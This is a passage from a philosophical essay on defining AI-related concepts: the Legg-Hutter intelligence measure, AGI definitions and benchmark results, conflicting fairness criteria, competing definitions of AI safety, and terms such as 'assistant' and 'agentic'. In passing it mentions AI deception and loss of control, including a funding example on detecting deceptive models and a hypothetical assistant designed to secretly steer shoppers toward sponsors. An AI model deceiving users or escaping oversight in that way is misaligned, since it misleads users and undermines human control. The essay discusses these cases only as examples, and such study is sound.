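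- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, when the program runs on a chosen "reference machine".
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and receives a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count can learn to do better.

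There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to reward this kind of reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor.

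The formula gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

The measure meets Carnap's requirement of exactness, but nobody can compute it. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would need to know which shorter programs eventually produce the right output, and no general method can determine which programs ever finish. Legg and Hutter replied by distinguishing a definition from a test. For example, if we defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They preferred to define the ideal cleanly and then look for ways to approximate it, such as testing agents in a random sample of environments.

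The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Reference machines, like programming languages, differ in how many instructions they need for the same task. Any of these machines can run another's programs using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight, so even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

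Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an auction. On one machine, the maze has a 3-bit program and the auction a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Ann's agent has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the auction, and Bob's agent has the reverse. Ann's agent has a weighted total of about 0.116, and Bob's has about 0.041. On a machine that reverses the program lengths, Bob's agent wins by the same margin.

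Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be extreme if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This machine gives almost all the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once an agent departs from the chosen behaviour. Other machines give a very low score to AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest score.

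Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are plainly contrived, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require each machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Carnap's measure m* had a similar weakness, because its values depended on the choice of vocabulary.

Carnap judged the fruitfulness of a mathematical concept by the theorems it led to. Legg and Hutter could point to proofs that AIXI performs well in many kinds of environment, but Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) doubts that anyone will prove much about the structure of Legg and Hutter's measure, because a theorem would either depend on arbitrary details of the definition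 or be too general to be strong. It also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex. Still, it credits Legg and Hutter with showing that an exact definition of intelligence is possible.

### Whether the requirements can rank the candidates

The four requirements can eliminate some candidates. Chen's example is defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Among serious candidates, the ranking depends on which requirement matters most, and Carnap didn't assign the requirements weights. The Legg and Hutter measure is the most exact, IQ scores are much easier to obtain, and Chen's proposal probably stays closest to everyday praise for clever people.

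The example of learning efficiency shows how much this affects Chen's results. He finds its fruitfulness satisfactory and rejects it mainly because it is too unlike the everyday concept of intelligence. But if fruitfulness comes first, as most commentators read Carnap, a researcher could accept the implication that people become less intelligent as they age, provided the new concept led to enough general laws. Nobody can know in advance whether it will. Chen's two early signs of fruitfulness are reasonable, but they show only that a concept is measurable, which Carnap warned is not enough.

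One approach is to start by deciding what the concept is for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wants a definition that lets independent evaluators settle whether a system qualifies, because contracts and regulations may depend on the answer. He derives five criteria from this purpose and links them to Carnap's requirements. For instance, a definition that compares machines with "humans" must specify which humans, and nobody may change the threshold after seeing the results. He grades each definition on each criterion but does not add up the grades, because a total would hide the disagreements.

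He also admits that other criteria would suit other purposes. A forecaster would want a concept tied to measurable trends, while someone who wanted to trigger safety measures early would accept false alarms. Tying the weights to a purpose gives people something to argue about besides their preferences, though it doesn't fully determine the weights.

### The same system passes and fails

Aguilera Briones tests the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the answer depends on how AGI is operationalised, or made measurable. If AGI means beating people at a set of tasks, the systems pass, provided we accept the set as broad enough. If it means doing most economically valuable work, the answer is unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers. On Google DeepMind's scale of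 performance and generality, the systems rank as "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI. They fail if AGI means matching an educated adult in every cognitive domain, and also if it means learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently.

The last of these results is already out of date. It relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles based on the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of them. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from a competition, but the increase is large. Scores on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, rose even faster. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported that leading models scored under 1 per cent and people 100 per cent when it launched in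 March. By November, GPT-6.2 had also reached 100 per cent.

Someone who accepts these puzzles as the measure of intelligence should now say that GPT-6.2 passes, though others may say that the puzzles never fully captured learning efficiency. Legg and Hutter's point about random sequences supports keeping the definition separate from any particular test. But if its supporters can detach the definition from every test a machine passes, it can't be used to settle claims about machine intelligence.

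The standard of matching an educated adult comes from *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on a theory that psychologists developed from human ability tests to divide cognition into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

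No newer scores seem to have appeared. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores in the original paper. The 57 per cent score is therefore for a 2025 model and does not show how close GPT-6.2 is to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. The weights do not affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that requires full marks in every domain, but they affect how far from AGI the system appears to be. If storing long-term memories counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57 to about 51 per cent. The percentages also make the definition look more exact than it is. It specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and evaluators may use the best tests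 available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but two careful evaluators could give the same system different scores.

People still announce AGI without choosing a definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but complains that Marcus then switched to ten different requirements taken from a bet, some of them closer to superintelligence.

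### Two criteria of fairness that conflict

Researchers have several exact definitions of "fairness" that are each simple, easy to compute and close to something people mean by the word, but the definitions conflict. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of the 100 applicants will default, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. In both groups, the model flags 80 per cent of those who will default and 20 per cent of those who will repay.

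| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Repayers flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies *equalised odds*, which requires the same error rates in both groups. In either group, an applicant who would repay has a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. But the model violates *predictive parity*, which requires a flag to be equally reliable in both groups. Flagged applicants from group B are as likely to repay as to default, yet the bank treats them the same as flagged applicants from group A, who are four times as likely to default as to repay.

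A better-designed model could not remove the conflict unless it stopped flagging repayers altogether. Among flagged applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is

(defaulters ÷ repayers in the group) × (share of defaulters flagged ÷ share of repayers flagged).

In group A this is 50/50 × 80/20, or 4 to 1. In group B it is 20/80 × 80/20, or 1 to 1. Equalised odds makes the second factor the same for both groups, so if the first factor differs, the reliability of a flag must differ too. If the model catches any defaulters, it can meet both criteria only if the groups default at the same rate or it never flags a repayer. If the bank could make flags in group B 80 per cent reliable while still catching 16 defaulters, it would flag only 4 of the 80 repayers there. Repayers in group A would then be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Alexandra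 Chouldechova in 2017 proved results of this kind.

Some people have concluded that the idea of algorithmic fairness is inconsistent. Fabian Beigang (2023) instead treated the two criteria as explicata that needed more work. According to Grote and Huang's *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, he first clarified the motivation for each criterion, then modified both while trying to keep their intuitive appeal, and finally proved that a model can satisfy the modified versions together.

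This revision necessarily loses some similarity. Where default rates differ and the model makes both kinds of mistake, any model that passes both revised criteria must fail at least one of the original criteria. Some models therefore count as fair under the revised criteria even though people had a recognised reason to call them unfair.

For example, suppose someone revises both criteria to compare only people with the same income. In both groups, 80 per cent of low earners and 5 per cent of high earners default. Group A has 60 low earners and group B has 20, which again produces 50 and 20 defaults. The model flags all low earners and nobody else. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags default, and it treats people with the same income the same way, so it passes both revised criteria. But it wrongly flags 12 of the 50 repayers in group A (24 per cent) and 4 of the 80 in group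 B (5 per cent).

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on why people objected to unequal error rates. If they objected because lenders treat similar applicants differently based on their group, the revised criteria capture the objection. If they objected because reliable borrowers in a poorer group are disadvantaged by the poverty of the people around them, the revised criteria no longer capture it. Proving that two criteria are compatible does not establish which objection people had.

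### Choosing a metric for a reason

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that anyone who chooses a metric should give an explanation of this kind. They distinguish a concept, such as justice, from its conceptions, which are more specific interpretations such as retributive or procedural justice. An evaluator should first ask why having the concept is valuable and which conception serves that function in the given setting. The appropriate conception might be consistent procedure in a court and equal access to care in a hospital. The evaluator should look for a metric only after choosing the conception it needs to capture.

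Reporting every available metric doesn't avoid the choice, because someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp illustrate the stakes with lending simulations by Liu and colleagues (2018). When a lender aimed for demographic parity, which means approving the same share of each group, it sometimes gave people in disadvantaged groups many loans they could not afford. In a substantial number of the simulations, the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. Equalising false positives, which here are loans to people who go on to default, avoided that disparity. If fairness in lending is meant to improve the position of disadvantaged borrowers, this is a reason to prefer equalising false positives.

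Their procedure begins with what the concept is for, much as Haslanger's does, and ends with the kind of exact concept Carnap wanted. The evaluator still faces hard choices, such as how to weight the parts of a conception to produce a single metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also note that some critics doubt whether statistics about a model's outputs can capture justice at all. But a stated conception gives the people affected something definite to dispute. A bank that compares only applicants with the same income would have to say that it takes fairness to mean treating equal risks equally, and the repayers in group A could answer that it should mean more.

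## Ameliorative inquiry applied to AI safety, and whether new definitions are adopted

The definition of "AI safety" first affects researchers, because it helps determine whose work funders and conferences accept as part of the field and whom governments consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use Haslanger's method to defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

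By this definition, someone who studies racial bias in hiring software works on AI safety just as much as someone who studies whether a future system might escape human control. But the definition doesn't include all ethical work on AI. A philosopher who asks what gives a company the right to exercise power through its models is studying legitimacy rather than harm. Someone who explores how AI could improve political representation is pursuing a benefit. A project can belong to several fields at once.

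### What the field's own definitions show

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception, which makes it close to the field's manifest concept. They argue that the operative concept, the one researchers apply in practice, is often narrower.

One narrow version, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Another narrow version, the Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. It differs from the Safety Conception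 only if it requires engineering methods as well as the aim of reducing harm. It therefore excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence for these narrow concepts is mostly definitions and mission statements. But in Haslanger's school example, only the teacher's marking revealed the operative concept. By that standard, a narrow mission statement is evidence of a narrow manifest concept. Better evidence of the operative concept would be the papers that safety conferences reject or the grants that funders refuse.

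This evidence is hard to get by counting papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts papers into AI ethics, AI safety and general machine learning, using a narrow definition of safety that it attributes to the field's research agendas. It classifies papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. It acknowledges that this makes its finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction".

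People can also read the same document as supporting either the broad or the narrow conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, as support for the broad conception because it discusses harmful behaviour by badly designed systems in general. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents the agenda as the paper that turned philosophers' worries about existential risk into technical problems. Groups of researchers seem more likely to use the term "AI safety" in different ways than to all share one narrow concept.

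### What unites the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two purposes for a concept of AI safety. It should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together, and it should help reduce the harms AI systems cause.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails the first purpose because much typical safety research has no special connection with catastrophes. Researchers who make models robust to hostile inputs, or who interpret models' internal workings, mostly study existing systems. A narrow definition also obscures the causes that different harms share. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text developers trained them on. They conclude that any narrower definition would lose such connections, while any broader one would add projects that don't aim to reduce harm.

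A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that researchers often study today's models in order to prevent future catastrophes. If a project's aim determines its field, this work still counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that these researchers must assume their results will carry over to later systems, and that only people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception will present their work this way. As a result, two people could run the same experiment and be working in different fields. But this can happen under the Safety Conception too, if one of them wants to prevent harm and the other only wants a higher test score.

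The argument from common causes is better, though it doesn't show that everyone should work together. Road safety includes brake design and drink-driving laws, but nobody expects brake engineers and criminologists to attend the same conferences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences to accept work on both social and catastrophic harms, and they want AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams. The case for these changes depends on whether they would reduce harm.

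### How much of the conclusion is built in

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects solely by how much harm they expect each project to prevent, and governments choose which experts to consult based on what those experts know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, only engineering projects and engineers count.

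Suppose a funder can afford two of these four projects. The numbers measure the harm that each would prevent.

| Project | Catastrophic? | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception by advanced models | Yes | 8 |
| Protecting private data | No | 7 |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Yes | 6 |
| Auditing hiring software for bias | No | 5 |

In the Safe Scenario, the funder chooses the first two projects and prevents 15 units of harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, the funder has to choose the two catastrophic projects and prevents 14. If the estimates are accurate, the Safe Scenario always prevents at least as much harm, because a funder who can choose any two projects can choose the catastrophic ones. This conclusion follows from how Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the scenarios, so it isn't evidence about real research communities.

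The Safety Conception defines which projects count as AI safety but doesn't rank them, so a community could adopt it and still fund whichever projects were fashionable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore need the further premise that people who accept the broad definition will rank projects by expected harm reduction. They acknowledge that a concept affects harm only indirectly, through research priorities and the choice of experts. They also point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what researchers read and whom the public treats as experts. This makes some effect plausible, but not necessarily a large one.

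The estimates also have to be accurate. If reviewers cannot tell whether a method for detecting deception will work on future systems, they might score it at 4 instead of 8. The funder in the Safe Scenario would then choose the work on private data and biological weapons, preventing 13 units of harm, while the funder in the Catastrophic Scenario would still prevent 14. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that already exist, which is a reason to expect this kind of error. But reviewers could also overrate speculative dangers, in which case a field restricted to catastrophes would waste more.

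A narrower field might also reduce more harm by specialising. Researchers who study bias already have their own conferences, including one on fairness, accountability and transparency. If they also have their own funding, excluding them from "AI safety" may do them little harm, and a small field with shared methods might progress faster. However, published defences of the narrow usage are hard to find. Writers who use it tend to treat it as established, as *Whose Safety?* does.

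Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reply that researchers with broader expertise are likely to have new ideas about catastrophic risks too. They also fear that companies could claim to worry about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Renaming the narrow field "AGI safety" would not satisfy them, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

Some readers may worry that the broad definition would take resources away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, people in the Safe Scenario will still put it first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't, but the comparison depends heavily on the estimates. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million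 would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody can show that a particular project achieves this. A community that believed such estimates could adopt the Safety Conception and keep its old priorities, though it would have to compare them with the alternatives.

### Who chose the purpose

The Safety Conception is meant to change how people set priorities. By contrast, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, mainly researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, wanted a definition of "AI assistant" that would leave most ethical questions open in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The definition had to pick out a class of systems that raise similar ethical and social questions. They chose conceptual engineering over conceptual analysis because the term was new and people used it loosely, so there might be no single concept to analyse.

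"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant might ask what food the user likes, check their calendar, search for options and fill in the booking form.

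A system's function is roughly what its designers intend it to do. An assistant that sends an email its user did not want is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. If "assistant" covered only systems that meet users' expectations, a discussion of assistants' safety would omit such failures. Gabriel and colleagues also excluded moral conditions, such as promoting the user's well-being, because people can reasonably disagree about how to design assistants.

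The definition still excludes some systems that regulators would want to include. Suppose a company designs a shopping assistant to secretly steer users towards its sponsors' products. The designers don't intend it to act in line with users' expectations, so it isn't an AI assistant by this definition.

In both cases the authors chose the purpose themselves, so Jenkins's question to Haslanger about who "we" are applies here too. Gabriel and most of his colleagues worked for a company that builds assistants. A consumer group might have wanted a definition that helps establish who is liable when an assistant makes a costly mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose harm reduction, which is hard to oppose in general, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work questioning whether an outcome is harmful, or whether anyone can measure it, often falls outside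 AI safety.

### Why some definitions spread

In an article forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, Grote and Huang ask what leads machine-learning researchers to adopt a revised concept. They begin with five functions that concepts serve in the field.

- **Unification.** "Loss function", the quantity that a model learns to minimise, lets researchers describe the training of very different models in the same way.
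- **Explanation.** "Performative prediction" means a forecast that changes what it forecasts. If a model predicts crime in a neighbourhood, more police go there and record more crime.
- **Guiding development.** The psychological concept of attention inspired a central mechanism of today's language models.
- **Guiding action.** "Interpretability" should help developers choose a model, but it covers so many properties that the philosopher Maya Krishnan proposed replacing it with more specific terms.
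- **Regulation.** European discrimination law is deliberately general so that member states can adapt it, whereas developers need an exact statistic to test a model.

Revising a concept to serve one of these functions better can make it worse at another.

Grote and Huang think new concepts spread more easily in machine learning than in everyday language, since a few influential papers or a textbook may be enough. But the revised concept has to cover roughly the same things as the old one, and researchers must be able to turn it into something a computer can calculate or test. Chollet's definition of intelligence spread widely with the help of a benchmark and a prize competition.

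Differential privacy is another success. Suppose an organisation publishes statistics and adds some random noise to protect the people in its data. Its method is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, including your data can make any published result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Grote and Huang argue that companies and governments find this definition of differential privacy useful because they can negotiate over two numbers. But the definition only limits the effect of including your data. If a differentially private study finds that smokers get more cancer, an insurer can infer that a smoker is at higher risk whether or not the smoker took part. People who think of privacy as control over what others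 can infer about them would want more than this.

Other concepts are too demanding to compute. Many researchers want fairness to cover people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 loan records would average fewer than ten people per combination. Some methods relax the standard for small groups, which weakens protection for people who are often already marginalised. Johannes Himmelreich and colleagues instead proposed a minimum standard of treatment for every group, but this allows large differences above the minimum. Grote and Huang accept that researchers may have to relax the ideal to get a usable concept. They add that a concept nobody can compute may still reveal what can't be represented mathematically, so a definition can be valuable even if it isn't widely adopted.

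The Safety Conception doesn't need to be computable in this sense, because funders and conference organisers would apply it by judgement. It may not need universal agreement either. Grote and Huang note that fairness researchers form a community without sharing a definition of fairness, because the word brings together related problems. The term "AI safety" could do the same for related safety problems.

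### Who benefits from double meanings

Some people have reasons to prefer ambiguous terms. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, discuss terms that have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. To the public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values. Developers usually operationalise it more narrowly, for example by training a model on people's preferences. A company can benefit from the broad meaning in its publicity and fall back on the narrow one when critics object.

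LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting". Speakers can do it without intending to deceive, as long as they could foresee the misunderstanding. "Agentic" is another of their examples. In everyday use, an agent has goals and may be morally responsible for its actions. In the technical sense, an agentic system is a loop in which a program generates text, uses other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

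They argue that such words make research seem novel, help companies stand out, give journalists better stories and attract investors. Anyone who benefits from this has a reason to resist an exact definition. Glosslighting depends on one word keeping both meanings, which a separate name like Carnap's Piscis prevents.

Much of their evidence comes from research papers, company statements and headlines, which show that both meanings are in use but not how many people draw the wrong conclusion. Their view that "agentic" mainly rebrands old designs also looks weaker now that AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But an agent's competence does not make it responsible for its actions, and a company could still use the word to shift blame.

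LaCroix and colleagues recommend literal, technical language and do not think a disclaimer excuses a misleading term. This criticism applies to Gabriel and colleagues, who call assistants "agents" but explain that they are not claiming assistants have beliefs or desires. It may also apply to Haslanger's use of "woman". She stated her new meaning openly, but she could foresee that many people would hear the old one.

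### Adapting a concept, or leaving it alone

The dispute over "agent" also raises the question of whether definitions should always aim at improvement. In *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, Hopster and Löhr (2023) argue that when a new technology disrupts our concepts, people often want only to keep those concepts working. Hopster and Löhr call this adaptation. By the 1960s, for example, mechanical ventilators could keep patients with no significant brain activity breathing. Doctors did not know whether to call these patients dead or whether their organs could be removed for transplant. The new concept of brain death, with rules for its use, resolved the uncertainty. It improved on the confusion that ventilators had caused, but nobody had needed the concept before ventilators existed.

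Hopster and Löhr apply this idea to a 2023 dispute. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, warning of "digital minds" that their creators could not control. Critics at the DAIR Institute, which studies AI ethics, replied that this language wrongly attributed agency to AI and that the people who build the systems should be accountable. Hopster and Löhr interpret the reply as an attempt to preserve a human-centred concept of agency, so that developers cannot pass responsibility to their products.

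Hopster and Löhr concede that adaptation and amelioration overlap. Whether a change counts as an improvement depends partly on whether we compare it with the confusion the technology caused or with the time before the technology. Haslanger's method, too, can recommend keeping the concept we have. But they usefully draw attention to neighbouring concepts. For instance, if people extend "love" to relationships with robots, they have to either credit robots with intentions or accept that love doesn't require intentions.

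Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, doubts that a concept such as understanding needs a single repaired definition. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he treats understanding as an ability that we judge by different standards in different practices. We might say that a schoolchild understands calculus because she can do her exercises, but we would expect more of a professor. For Stokhof, "Do AI systems understand?" therefore has no simple yes-or-no answer, because the answer depends on the purpose and on whom or what we are comparing them with. Some practices also require a kind of autonomy. For example, we expect a conversation partner to raise new but related topics, which a pocket calculator cannot do, however difficult its calculations.

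Stokhof accuses conceptual engineers of assuming that some concepts are objectively more correct and should replace others. This criticism is unfair to Carnap, who denied that an explication could be correct and who let ordinary words keep their other uses. The criticism applies better to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want researchers and policymakers to share one operative concept of AI safety.

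Stokhof accepts that people sometimes need to stipulate a meaning, as they do in contracts. A hospital buying software to explain test results could specify that the software "understands" a result if it answers patients' questions correctly and recognises when a patient needs a doctor. A school buying mathematics tutoring software would need a different definition.
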